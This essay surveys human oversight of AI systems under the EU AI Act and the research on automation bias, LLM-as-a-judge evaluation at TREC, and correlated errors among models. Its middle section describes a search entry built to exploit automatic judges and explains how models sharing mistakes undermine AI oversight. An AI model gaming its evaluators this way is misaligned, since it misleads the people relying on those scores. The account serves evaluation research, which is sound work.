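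A listed system that grades a school essay needs a human overseer, but a provider can let an AI judge decide whether a model's answers would help someone build a biological weapon, even though an error there could hurt far more people. The rules differ because Article 14 protects the individual whose essay is graded, while Article 55 concerns dangers to society at large. The Code partly makes up for the lack of a human oversight requirement by requiring evaluations to be rigorous and reproducible, whether people or models do the scoring.

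### Can people do what Article 14 asks?

The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. It also lists common but mistaken assumptions, including that operators have the authority to decide, that people and machines work better together, and that explanations improve oversight. If these assumptions are wrong, overseers could have every ability Article 14 lists and still let errors through.

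*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) raised this problem before the Act became law. Green collected 41 policy documents on government algorithms, of which 23 were proposed or enacted laws, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned two controversial families of risk-scoring tools. The least demanding policies restrict decisions that are "solely" automated. Others stress that officials keep their discretion, and the most demanding require "meaningful" human involvement. Article 14 seems closest to the last group because it addresses automation bias and the overseer's understanding of the system.

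Green concluded that the vast majority of research suggests people can't reliably perform any of the oversight functions these policies require. He argued that the policies also do harm, because a promise of human review makes it easier to adopt a bad algorithm, and the official who signs off then takes the blame for it.

His survey is good evidence that lawmakers required oversight without checking whether it worked, but its evidence about reviewers is second-hand, and many of the experiments in this literature used online volunteers rather than officials. He also defines oversight narrowly, as human judgment at the moment an algorithm returns a particular prediction. His criticism therefore mostly doesn't cover people who monitor a system's error rates and switch it off, though Article 14 counts them as overseers too.

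Experts also follow bad advice. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms on a standard scale with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. In the main set of 40 images, 12 suggestions were wrong. The least experienced readers classified about 80% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced readers fell from 82% to 45%. Readers had more reason to be on guard than they would in a hospital, where good software makes far fewer mistakes, but less reason to take the task seriously, because no patient's treatment depended on it.

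### The Commission's experiment on discriminatory advice

The Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, tested whether oversight prevents discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) began with 528 people in Italy and Germany who played applicants. The applicants did sums for five minutes, which measured how good they would be as employees. They also received a loan in a game and chose how much of the proceeds to repay, which measured how good they would be as borrowers.

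The researchers then trained models to predict these results from the applicants' characteristics. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and somewhat favoured Germans. The "fair" models left out both characteristics and were less accurate (about 85% instead of 91%).

Finally, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between two applicants 12 times. Of these, 460 had no AI, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 from a generic one. Their pay depended on how well one of the applicants they chose had done.

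Without AI, the professionals slightly favoured women. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the generic model they discriminated against women. The generic model also led them to discriminate against Italians. They were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one, even though the researchers had told them that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate. This is discouraging because the law relies on awareness of a bias to protect against it, although a short notice isn't the same as training.

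However, even when the model clearly preferred one applicant, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe this behavior as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. I think the data suggest that the two are not opposites.

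 The professionals threw away most of the useful advice and still absorbed enough of the discriminatory advice to change who got the job.

In follow-up interviews with 13 of the participants, they said they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Their pay in the experiment rewarded performance and not fairness, so the results can't show whether they failed to notice the discrimination or noticed and accepted it. A summary by the Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination, which fits either explanation.

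HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes an American experiment in which people followed the AI much more closely. At the University of Washington, participants picked three of five job candidates to interview, first without AI and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased suggestions. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, and details such as names signalled their race. Participants favoured the same group as the AI up to 90% of the time.

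The designs may explain much of the difference. When candidates are equally qualified, reviewers lose nothing by following the AI and avoid having to choose. The European applicants, however, differed in education, income and interview score. The European professionals had also stated their own preferences before seeing any advice, which may have made them stick to those preferences. Neither experiment reproduces a recruiter's job, since recruiters can phone candidates, ask colleagues, or learn months later that someone they hired performed badly.

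### What the averages across experiments show

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 100 experiments to find out whether people and AI do better together than apart. They measured differences with Hedges' $g$, which divides the gap between two groups' average results by the spread of individual results:

$$g = J \cdot \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{together}} - \bar{x}_{\text{best alone}}}{s}$$

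Here $s$ is the pooled standard deviation and $J$ is a small-sample correction factor slightly below 1. On average, people working with AI did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, with $g = -0.23$ (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If the better of the two averages 80 points alone on a test with a standard deviation of 10, the combination would average about 77.7.

The combination gained when people were better than the AI, and lost when the AI was better. Simple arithmetic shows how a reviewer can have this effect. Suppose an AI returns yes-or-no verdicts and is wrong with probability $e$. A reviewer overturns a share $c$ of the wrong verdicts and a share $f$ of the right ones. She reduces the number of errors only if

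$$c\,e > f\,(1 - e)$$

If an AI is wrong one time in five, a human reviewer makes the final verdicts more accurate only if she overturns wrong verdicts at more than four times the rate at which she overturns right ones. If the AI is wrong one time in fifty, she has to overturn wrong verdicts at more than 49 times that rate. A careful reviewer who improves on a poor AI's verdicts can therefore reduce accuracy when she reviews a good AI with the same care.

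Most of the systems in the 2024 analysis weren't generative AI. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative systems in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents for most of the work. The agents screened 15,495 records, read the papers that passed and kept 420, while the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. People with AI did better than people alone ($g = 0.53$, interval 0.45 to 0.61) but worse than the better of people or AI alone ($g = -0.35$, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Better models haven't removed this shortfall, but the two analyses cover different tasks, so comparing them can't show whether it has grown.

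Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the new analysis include the AI's performance without a person. An employer can't use the rest to judge whether a reviewer adds anything to an AI that could work alone. The results also mix speed, accuracy and creative quality, and they vary enormously between experiments. Their average is a good reason to doubt that adding a person always helps, but it is too broad to predict well what one hospital's reviewers will do.

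Another mismatch is that Vaccaro and colleagues measure average performance, while Article 14 is meant to prevent harm. A reviewer who wrongly overturns ten harmless verdicts but stops one disastrous one lowers the average but still serves the article's purpose.

### Whether reviewers keep their skills

Laboratory studies last about an hour, but an overseer may work with the same system for years. Her ability to override it then depends on skills she no longer practises, a concern Bainbridge raised in 1983.

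Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in real colonoscopies, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen during an examination. The 19 experienced doctors in the study then used it for some patients but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. The share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

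A plausible explanation is that doctors who rely on the software gradually lose skill or attention and become worse at noticing what it misses. But the study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI over those months, so the patients or the workload may have changed too. The detection rate in examinations with the software switched on supports this doubt, because at 25.3% it was also lower than before the software arrived. Either the later patients had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors had declined by more than the software could make up for.

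Unlike the experiments, the study covered experienced professionals doing their ordinary work. It can't isolate the cause, and it measured how well doctors perform without AI, which is related to but different from how well they check AI.

### What oversight is for

If accuracy were the only purpose of oversight, these results would favour removing the human reviewer wherever the AI is better. Defenders of oversight answer that it also serves accountability and contestability. They argue that a person should be answerable for each decision, and that anyone affected, such as a rejected applicant, should be able to challenge it before someone with the power to change it.

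In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) argue that an effective overseer needs enough causal power over the system and its effects, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. They argue that meeting these four conditions is equivalent to being morally responsible and having fitting intentions. If they are right, an employer can't excuse ineffective oversight by saying that at least someone is responsible, because an overseer without the necessary knowledge or power would be only a "liability sponge", like the officials in Green's criticism.

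The case for contestability is stronger. A teacher who reviews a grade after a student complains has a specific claim to investigate, such as a page the model didn't read. She reviews a few cases instead of thousands, and errors are probably much more common among them, so the inequality above is easier to satisfy. But she helps only students who complain, and many won't know they have grounds to. Article 14 itself gives them no right to such a review.

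Johann Laux's *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023) makes a related distinction between arrangements in which no decision exists until a person makes it and those in which a person corrects a decision the AI has already made. Laux accepts that overseers may lack competence or have bad incentives. Drawing on democratic theory, he wants safeguards like those democracies use because they don't assume that officials are reliable, such as limiting terms of office, requiring reasons, spreading decisions over several people and letting courts review them.

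In an experiment, Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the interface made them think first, for example by asking for their own decision before showing the AI's advice. People liked the most effective designs least, so an employer who asks staff which screen they prefer will tend to choose a less effective one. Participants were choosing ingredients for healthier meals, so the results may not apply to decisions such as who gets a loan.

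Evidence on whether explanations help people use AI advice is mixed. In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI that provided explanations, though the comparison doesn't show that the explanations caused the difference. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine report an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Both results could occur if explanations make people more willing to follow advice, whether or not it is good. The same article, whose title is a call for mandatory tests of human oversight, also describes cases where oversight worked, including child welfare experts who corrected wrong algorithmic advice.

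In a simple version of such a test, a deployer could slip 50 verdicts it knows to be wrong into a reviewer's normal queue and count how many she catches. If she catches 40, her true detection rate is probably between 67% and 89%, provided the planted errors resemble real ones. The deployer would also have to count the correct verdicts she overturns, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

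Article 14 doesn't specify what result would be good enough. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is hard to define when oversight is "effective", or when an overseer understands a system's limits well enough. Checklists require few resources but may pass oversight that doesn't work, while experiments require many and need repeating when the system or its users change. Technical standards were supposed to fill in such details. According to the European Parliament, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, and it covers quality management.

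Before a public agency adopts an algorithm for important decisions, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency couldn't start using the algorithm without approval. Under Article 14, a provider has to make oversight possible, but a deployer can begin using the system without measuring whether its overseers catch mistakes.

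## 2023 to 2026: Scales of automation written for AI evaluators

In 2023, researchers who wanted to automate the evaluation of search engines wrote a scale of automation for judges that assess the output of other machines. Most experiments on human oversight study a different case, in which people review a machine's advice about other people.

To compare search engines, researchers need to know which documents answer which queries. They traditionally pay people to label each document as relevant or not, sometimes in several grades. The best-known example is the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), organised by the American standards institute NIST. In its eighth round, assessors had to judge more than 86,000 documents for 50 queries. Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* that this took over 700 hours and cost about $15,000.

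### From human judgment to "beyond human"

The scale began in January 2023 at a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. The seminar's report, *Frontiers of Information Access Experimentation for Research and Education* (Bauer, Carterette and colleagues, 2023), contains a draft with nine steps, each dividing the work between human and machine. Later that year Faggioli and colleagues, largely the same people, merged the steps into four levels. The last column of the table gives the nearest of Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels, where there is one.

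| Dagstuhl step | Human / machine | Level in the 2023 paper | Nearest 1978 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person judges unaided | 100 / 0 | Human judgment | 1 |
| Software highlights terms and groups similar documents | 99 / 1 | Human judgment | 1 |
| A person judges a model's summary of the document | 80 / 20 | AI assistance | 1 |
| A person writes questions that a relevant document should answer, and a machine checks how many it answers | 60 / 30 | AI assistance | None |
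| Each does what it is better at | 50 / 50 | AI assistance | None |
| Two machines judge, and a person picks the better judgment | 32 / 58 | Human verification | 2 |
| A machine judges, and a person verifies | 30 / 60 | Human verification | 5 |
| A machine judges alone, as well as a person | 0 / 100 | Fully automated | 7 or higher |
| A machine judges alone, better than a person | 0 / 100 | Fully automated | 7 or higher |

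The working group doesn't explain what the percentages measure. They could stand for hours, documents or influence on the result, and three of the splits add up to only 90%. It's safest to read them as a rough ordering.

The last step, "beyond human", is hard to measure, as both sources point out. If human labels are the standard, a model that disagrees with the assessors on 50 documents is marked wrong 50 times, even if it was right about all of them. Researchers would need other evidence to tell that the model had become more accurate than the assessors.

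Compared with the 1978 scale, the spectrum has more detail on how a person and a machine can share the thinking, and much less on what happens after the machine has decided. It has no equivalent of level 6, where a person has a limited time to stop an action, and it doesn't distinguish machines that report their decisions from those that don't. This is reasonable for search evaluation, because a relevance label in a file does nothing by itself, and a researcher who finds a mistake a month later can correct it and recompute the scores. For an evaluator that blocks commands or rejects applicants, the missing levels may be the ones people care about most.

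The spectrum also includes a person writing the criteria while a machine applies them, an arrangement the older scale has no level for. Sheridan and Verplank's levels cover choosing and carrying out an action, on the assumption that somebody knows what a good choice is.

*Who determines what is relevant?* (2024) restates the four levels and renames the middle two, changing "AI assistance" to "model in the loop" and "human verification" to "human in the loop". The latter name overstates the human role in one arrangement at that level, where several models judge each document and a person might step in only when the models disagree. When the models agree, their judgment stands without anyone's approval, so the human is out of the loop for those documents by most definitions that governments and campaigners use. The article opposes leaving relevance judgments entirely to models and calls for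 more research on the two middle levels.

### Can a model replace the assessors?

In early 2023, Faggioli and colleagues tried the fully automated end of their own scale by having OpenAI's GPT-3.5 relabel 10,828 pairs of questions and passages from a 2021 TREC exercise. Each label cost about one cent, compared with 25 cents for a human label in a similar project.

The model's labels often differed from the human ones. Of the 3,427 passages that assessors had marked as relevant, the model labelled only 1,433 as relevant. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.26, compared with 0.52 between two sets of human judgments in a comparable experiment. But when Faggioli and colleagues used the model's labels to rank the 63 sets of search results that teams had submitted, the ranking was similar to the official one. Kendall's tau, the correlation between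 rankings, was 0.86 on one standard measure, and the same entry came first in both.

These two results are compatible because a system's score is an average over many labels. If a model overlooks half of the relevant passages, but does so equally for every system, all the scores change and the order stays the same. Wrong labels distort a ranking only if they favour some systems over others, and the dispute over full automation is mostly about whether they do.

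Shivani Upadhyay and colleagues made the boldest claim for automation after analysing TREC's 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model looks up documents and writes an answer from them. They used UMBRELA, a tool that has a language model label passages, to rank 75 retrieval submissions, and its ranking matched the human one with a tau of 0.89. They concluded that such labels "can replace fully manual judgments" for measuring how well whole systems perform. They also tried having UMBRELA filter the passages before people judged them, and having people refine its labels. Neither brought the ranking closer to the fully manual one, so they saw no obvious benefit in keeping a human in the loop.

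Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, reanalysed the same data and disagreed. They object that weak systems inflate the 0.89, since almost any judge can tell a terrible search engine from a good one. Researchers with a new method need to know whether it beats the best existing systems, and near the top the two rankings diverge. Without ties, the share of pairs that two rankings put in opposite order is

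$$\frac{1-\tau}{2}$$

Among the top 20 submissions, tau was 0.51, so UMBRELA and the human assessors ranked roughly a quarter of the pairs in opposite order.

Some of that drop would probably occur with any two judges, because the best systems have similar scores. Clarke and Dietz don't report how well two human panels agree about the top 20, and people had judged only 27 queries. The figure is good evidence that the model's labels can't replace this human panel for fine comparisons, but weaker evidence that another human panel would have done better.

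Their more serious objection is circularity. Ian Soboroff of NIST, who took part in the Dagstuhl working group, had argued that "retrieval and evaluation are the same problem." A program that decides whether a document is relevant is already a search engine of sorts. If it is the best one available, any competitor can get a perfect score by building the program into its own system. If a competitor is better, it will lose marks for finding relevant documents that the program wrongly labels irrelevant.

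A team from Clarke's university had tested this in the 2024 track by building an entry to exploit automatic judges. The team pooled the top 20 documents from each of 15 preliminary searches, had GPT-4o grade them, and then had a model compare the best-graded ones in pairs. The entry ranked 5th under UMBRELA's labels and 28th under the human labels.

Another entry from the same team suggests that honest competitors will do something similar, because including a judge model can improve a search engine. The entry used a model's relevance grades to reorder a baseline system's results, which raised the system from 9th to 4th place in the human ranking.

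Clarke and Dietz simulated what would happen if everybody did. They reordered every submission with UMBRELA's labels and then compared the human and automatic rankings again:

| Systems compared | Tau, as submitted | Tau, after all use the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 5 | – | −0.40 |

The negative value comes from five systems, which make only ten pairs, so the scores are stronger evidence. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 on UMBRELA's labels and between 0.68 and 0.72 on human labels. The simulation is a worst case, since each system used exactly the labels later used to score it. Real developers would have a different prompt or model, so the inflation would be smaller.

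The 0.89 therefore comes from systems that mostly weren't designed with the judge in mind. It may not hold for the next generation, whose developers know how the judge works.

### Agreement in 2025 and 2026

TREC has kept using both kinds of labels. Its 2025 RAG track replaced short queries with longer descriptions of what a user wants to know. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports that an ensemble of models again ranked whole systems much as people did, but agreed with them less closely on individual queries. The same two retrieval systems came first and second in both rankings, but the one that people ranked fourth came eighth in the ensemble's ranking. Teams could also submit automatic relevance labels on a five-point scale. The best of these matched the human label only 30% to 34% of the time.

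TREC counts the "nuggets" in a written answer, which are short facts that a good answer should include. In 2025, people and a model checked answers from 20 systems against the same human-edited nuggets, and the model gave every system a higher score than people did. The best system got 0.39 from people and 0.48 from the model.

In 2026 the difference was reversed for at least one system. Irankhah, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026), in *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG*, report that their answers covered 46.1% of the essential facts according to human assessors and 7.7% according to the automatic procedure. A result for one system can't show whether the automatic procedure also ranked systems less accurately. A developer who saw only the automatic figure would have thought the answers nearly worthless, and lowering that figure to correct for the previous year's leniency would have increased the error.

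Agreement between automatic and human judgments can depend on the task, even within one project. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) describes a TREC exercise on helping readers decide whether to trust a news story. Automatic and human rankings had a tau of 0.678 on one of its tasks and 0.872 on the other. On the second task, the automatic judge gave the same label as people 86.7% of the time, but kappa was only 0.50, probably because one label was so common that much of the agreement could have occurred by chance.

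Judges do better when they have a reference answer. Han and colleagues tested 54 models this way, and 27 agreed with the human experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another, or better. The kappa among the experts was 0.80, so the task was also much clearer for people than judging relevance is.

TREC moved towards this design in another 2025 exercise, where the task was to predict which of many language models could answer a question. NIST's assessors were supposed to label the models' answers. According to *Overview of the TREC 2025 Million Large Language Models track* (2026), they instead wrote correct answers to 37 of the 50 questions, and GPT-5 compared every model's response with those, so the assessors influenced every verdict while doing less judging themselves.

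Results outside search vary at least as much. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) compares 13 healthcare studies in which the correlation between judges and experts ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. Two small open models in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) had correlations of only 0.275 and 0.340.

A judge's agreement with humans also depends on which humans are asked. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used 1,600 summaries that both experts and crowdworkers had rated. One judge's scores correlated 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings and 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers' average ratings were reliable, so they weren't answering at random. They seem to have valued something else, and the experts' ratings predicted theirs no better than the judge's scores did. A company that reports "agreement with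 humans" should therefore say which humans it asked.

### Correcting verdicts or writing the criteria

Laura Dietz, who helped to write the 2023 spectrum, now argues that its "human verification" scheme often fails. In this scheme, the model judges and a person corrects it, as a compromise when full automation is too risky. Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, calls the failure the "rubber-stamp effect".

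A reviewer who sees the AI judge's score before forming her own opinion tends to stay close to it. Under time pressure, she approves most scores without much thought. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* cites a 2024 experiment by Agudo and colleagues in which people who saw the machine's assessment first usually agreed with it, even when it was wrong. Developers may feed the reviewer's approvals back to the judge as examples of correct verdicts. These examples include mistakes she approved, which the next version of the judge will be more likely to repeat.

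People don't always rubber-stamp an AI's output. In the European Commission's hiring experiment, professionals ignored much of the AI's advice. But they had stated a preference before seeing the advice, which reviewers of finished verdicts don't do.

Having people label everything before they see the model's verdict avoids anchoring, but Dietz thinks it is too demanding. The quality of a long answer is hard to express in one number, and people change their standards as they go. A reviewer who has read thirty answers may realise that she should have penalised missing sources from the start.

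She proposes instead that people decide what a good answer must contain and that the model check whether each answer contains it. In her example, an expert evaluates answers about the effects of the avocado trade. The expert reads some of them in random order, without knowing which system wrote each one, and highlights a sentence about criminal groups in Mexico. She adds a note that avocados' popularity has led to more crime. The model then turns the note into a question, which she can edit: "How has rising demand for avocados contributed to crime in Mexico?"

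The expert marks the point as something an answer must have, should have or should avoid. Before she commits to it, the tool shows her which answers would get credit for it and quotes the relevant passages. If the point is so broad that every answer passes, she can narrow it. The model then applies the finished list of points to every answer, and she inspects the resulting ranking.

It is sensible to show the person setting up an AI judge some answers at the beginning. In *Human-Centered Design Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Pan, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) interviewed eight practitioners at a large technology company while they set up an AI judge. One of them struggled because he had to define the criteria before he could see any output. Several rounds of revision were normal.

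Dietz's method also weakens the circularity objection, because the judge has a list of facts that an expert wrote afterwards and kept secret. A competing search engine can copy the judge model but still lacks that list.

The method assumes that matching facts to text is easy for a model. TREC's 2025 results support this for rankings. When people had edited the nuggets and a model only matched them, scores based on essential facts ranked systems more like the fully manual procedure than when models also wrote the nuggets. The scores themselves can still be far off, as the gap between 46.1% and 7.7% in 2026 shows.

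Anchoring could also return in some places. An expert may accept the model's wording of her note without checking that it means the same thing. At the end, she can change the weights of the criteria if the ranking doesn't fit her impression of the systems. This can reveal a bad criterion, but it also lets her adjust the list until her favourite system ranks first. Dietz describes a prototype, so nobody knows yet whether experts who use it write better criteria than experts who start from a blank page.

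### Judging everything and checking a sample

In Dietz's scheme, people work before the model does. In Kim's *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), people rate a random sample after the model has judged. Developers usually compare a judge with human ratings once, then discard those ratings and rely on the judge. Kim instead uses the human ratings to correct the judge's average.

In the first stage, the model rates all $N$ items. In the second, people rate some of them, and the researcher sets each item's probability $\pi_i$ of being in that sample. Let $X_i$ be the model's rating and $Y_i$ the human rating. If the model's rating serves directly as the prediction of the human one, Kim's estimator of the average human rating becomes

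$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{N} X_i + \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{sample}} \frac{Y_i - X_i}{\pi_i}\right]$$

The first sum is the total of the model's ratings. The second adds up the differences between human and model ratings, giving each difference more weight if its item was less likely to be sampled.

Suppose an AI evaluator passes 800 of 1,000 answers, an average of 0.80. A person then rates a random 100 of them, so $\pi_i = 0.1$. The evaluator had passed 81 of these 100, and she passes 74. The differences add up to −7, which becomes −70 after division by 0.1. The estimate is (800 − 70) / 1,000 = 0.73. Her sample alone would have given 0.74, but the evaluator passed 81% of the sample and only 80% of the full set, so the sample appears to contain slightly more good answers, and the estimator corrects for that.

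The correction works even if the evaluator is badly biased, because the researcher knows how the sample was drawn. A bad evaluator only makes the estimate less precise. Kim calculates how many human ratings are necessary to match the precision of $n^*$ human ratings without a model. If every item has the same chance $\pi$ of selection, and $R^2$ is the squared correlation between human and model ratings, then

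$$\frac{1}{n^*} = \frac{1}{N}\left[1 + \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,(1-R^2)\right]$$

and the number of human ratings is $\pi N$. For the precision of 200 human ratings, with 2,000 ratings from a model, this gives:

| Correlation between human and model | Human ratings needed |
|---|---|
| 0.84 (Kim's example, $R^2 = 0.70$) | 65 |
| 0.69 (the median of the 13 healthcare studies) | About 110 |
| 0.34 (the better of the two small open models) | About 179 |

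In this example, a good evaluator saves two thirds of the human work, and a poor one hardly any. Adding model ratings can't reduce the number of human ratings needed below $n^*(1-R^2)$. It makes sense to collect more human ratings where the model is less reliable, although in Kim's examples this saves at most about 13% compared with sampling everything equally. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) reaches a compatible result with a different correction, finding that corrected model verdicts can give a more precise estimate than human ratings alone, but only under some conditions.

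In Kim's example with 65 human ratings, people rate about 3% of the items, which would put the design close to full automation on the Dagstuhl scale. But the accuracy of the final average depends on those ratings, so the share of work people do is a poor measure of their influence.

The correction adjusts the average but not individual verdicts. This works for a developer who wants to compare two models, but knowing that the grader is seven points too generous on average doesn't help a student whose exam wasn't in the sample.

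The design also depends on the human ratings being independent of the model's. If the reviewer sees the model's rating first and goes along with it, $Y_i - X_i$ shrinks towards zero, so the formula applies almost no correction and the evaluator looks accurate even if it isn't.

### Evaluators that make the same mistakes

Using several models instead of one helps catch errors only if the models make different errors. Faggioli and colleagues warned in 2023 that models trained on similar web text might give highly correlated judgments. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, the two small models' ratings correlated 0.531 with each other, well above either model's correlation with human ratings.

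Larger studies in 2025 found the problem across the industry. Elliot Kim and colleagues examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of benchmark questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree a third of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them.

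This weakens the arrangement in which a person steps in only when two judges disagree. Suppose each judge gets 10 of 100 yes-or-no verdicts wrong. If their errors are independent, they will share about one, and the person will see nearly all the rest. If half of each judge's errors coincide, five wrong verdicts will pass unreviewed. Better models make fewer errors, but the other judge may miss a larger share of them.

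In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues measured how far models' mistakes overlap and found that judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. Clarke and Dietz cite work by Balog and colleagues that found judges had "a clear and substantial bias" towards search systems built on language models.

Such bias is hard to distinguish from a correct preference. Human assessors did rate results as better after a language model reordered them, so a judge that favours systems using this method may sometimes be right. Only a comparison with evidence from outside the models, such as human ratings or known answers, can show how much of the preference is justified. An unjustified preference would be especially harmful when a model decides whether its own work is finished, because the model would stop before a human reviewer would have let it.

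### Levels defined by the user's role

The scales for search evaluators assume that a verdict is a label in a file. Evaluators increasingly work as agents, which choose what to read, run tests and act on what they find. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by what the user does. They didn't write them for evaluators, but the levels fit one fairly well. The right-hand column applies them to an evaluator that looks for misconduct in the records of other agents' sessions:

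| User's role | Division of work | What the evaluator might do |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user directs, and the agent helps on request | Finds every deleted file in a session she has chosen |
| Collaborator | They plan and work together, and either can take over | Labels half of the sessions while she labels the others |
| Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences | Labels all sessions, but asks whether a harmless breach of the rules counts |
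| Approver | The agent asks only in risky or previously specified situations | Asks before it reports a session as sabotage |
| Observer | The agent works alone, and the user can monitor and stop it | Labels and reports everything, while she can read the log and switch it off |

This scale brings back the ability to stop the machine, which the search spectrum left out. Even its top level has an off switch, so an observer who is watching is on the loop. The scale also covers evaluators that ask questions, which neither the 1978 scale nor the search spectrum describes well. The answer to one question, such as how to treat harmless breaches, can settle hundreds of verdicts.

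If the evaluator asks for approval only before it reports sabotage, the approver reviews every accusation but never sees the sessions that the evaluator wrongly labels as harmless. X-ray software that sends a radiologist only the images it flags as abnormal has the same gap.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang treat autonomy as a design decision separate from the agent's capability. A developer can therefore make the user an operator of a very accurate evaluator, or only an observer of a poor one. The user's role can also change during a single evaluation. Under Dietz's method, the expert is close to an operator while writing the criteria and becomes an observer once the model starts to apply them.

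The word "user" causes more problems for evaluators than for other agents, because an evaluator's user may not be the person who bears the consequences. Someone who books a flight through an agent suffers if it picks the wrong date. When a school or an employer uses an evaluator, the consequences may fall on a student or an applicant, who has no role at any of the five levels.

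## May 2026: The European Commission's line between preparing a judgment and making one

The EU AI Act's high-risk category exists largely to protect the people a verdict affects, such as students and job applicants. A system can enter the category in two ways. It can be a regulated product that needs an outside safety assessment, or a safety component of such a product, as with many medical devices. Or its provider can intend it for a use listed in Annex III.

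Annex III covers eight areas, including biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement and the courts, but only certain uses within each area count as high-risk. Education has four such uses: deciding who gets into a school or course, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing which level of education suits someone, and detecting cheating during tests. The list is exhaustive, though the Commission can add to it.

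A system with a listed use is high-risk unless its provider can show that Article 6(3) exempts it. The text of the article, reproduced in *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, exempts systems that pose no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". At least one of four conditions must hold:

- (a) The system performs a narrow procedural task.
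- (b) It improves the result of something a person has already finished.
- (c) It looks for patterns in how people have decided, or for departures from those patterns, and isn't meant to change a finished assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
- (d) It does preparatory work for an assessment.

The Commission calls this exemption a filter. Its conditions are short and leave providers unsure about common cases, such as a model that ranks applications for an official who then decides. The Commission therefore had to publish guidelines with examples by 2 February 2026, according to Datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. It published a draft on 19 May. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. No final version seems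 to have appeared by early December.

Even the final guidelines won't be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the law firm Addleshaw Goddard sees the draft as a strong sign of how the Commission will assess systems, and expects national authorities to follow it.

### The provider's purpose and the human's role

The European Commission determines what a system is for from the provider's instructions, contracts, advertising and technical documents. A clause in the terms of service that rules out exam grading won't help a company whose website shows teachers grading exams with its product. If a provider presents a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's purpose includes those uses.

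A school can also become a provider without meaning to if it takes a chatbot that isn't a high-risk system and sets it up to grade final exams. This changes the chatbot's intended purpose, so the school may take on a provider's duties, which are much heavier than those of an organisation that only uses a system.

Since only the purpose counts, a provider can't take a system off the list by having a person approve every output. The European Commission treats human oversight under Article 14 as a duty that comes with high-risk status. Human involvement can matter for the filter only as evidence of what task is left for the software. If a teacher has already graded every exam, this helps to show that the software only refines or checks finished work, but her approval of grades the software assigned would not show that.

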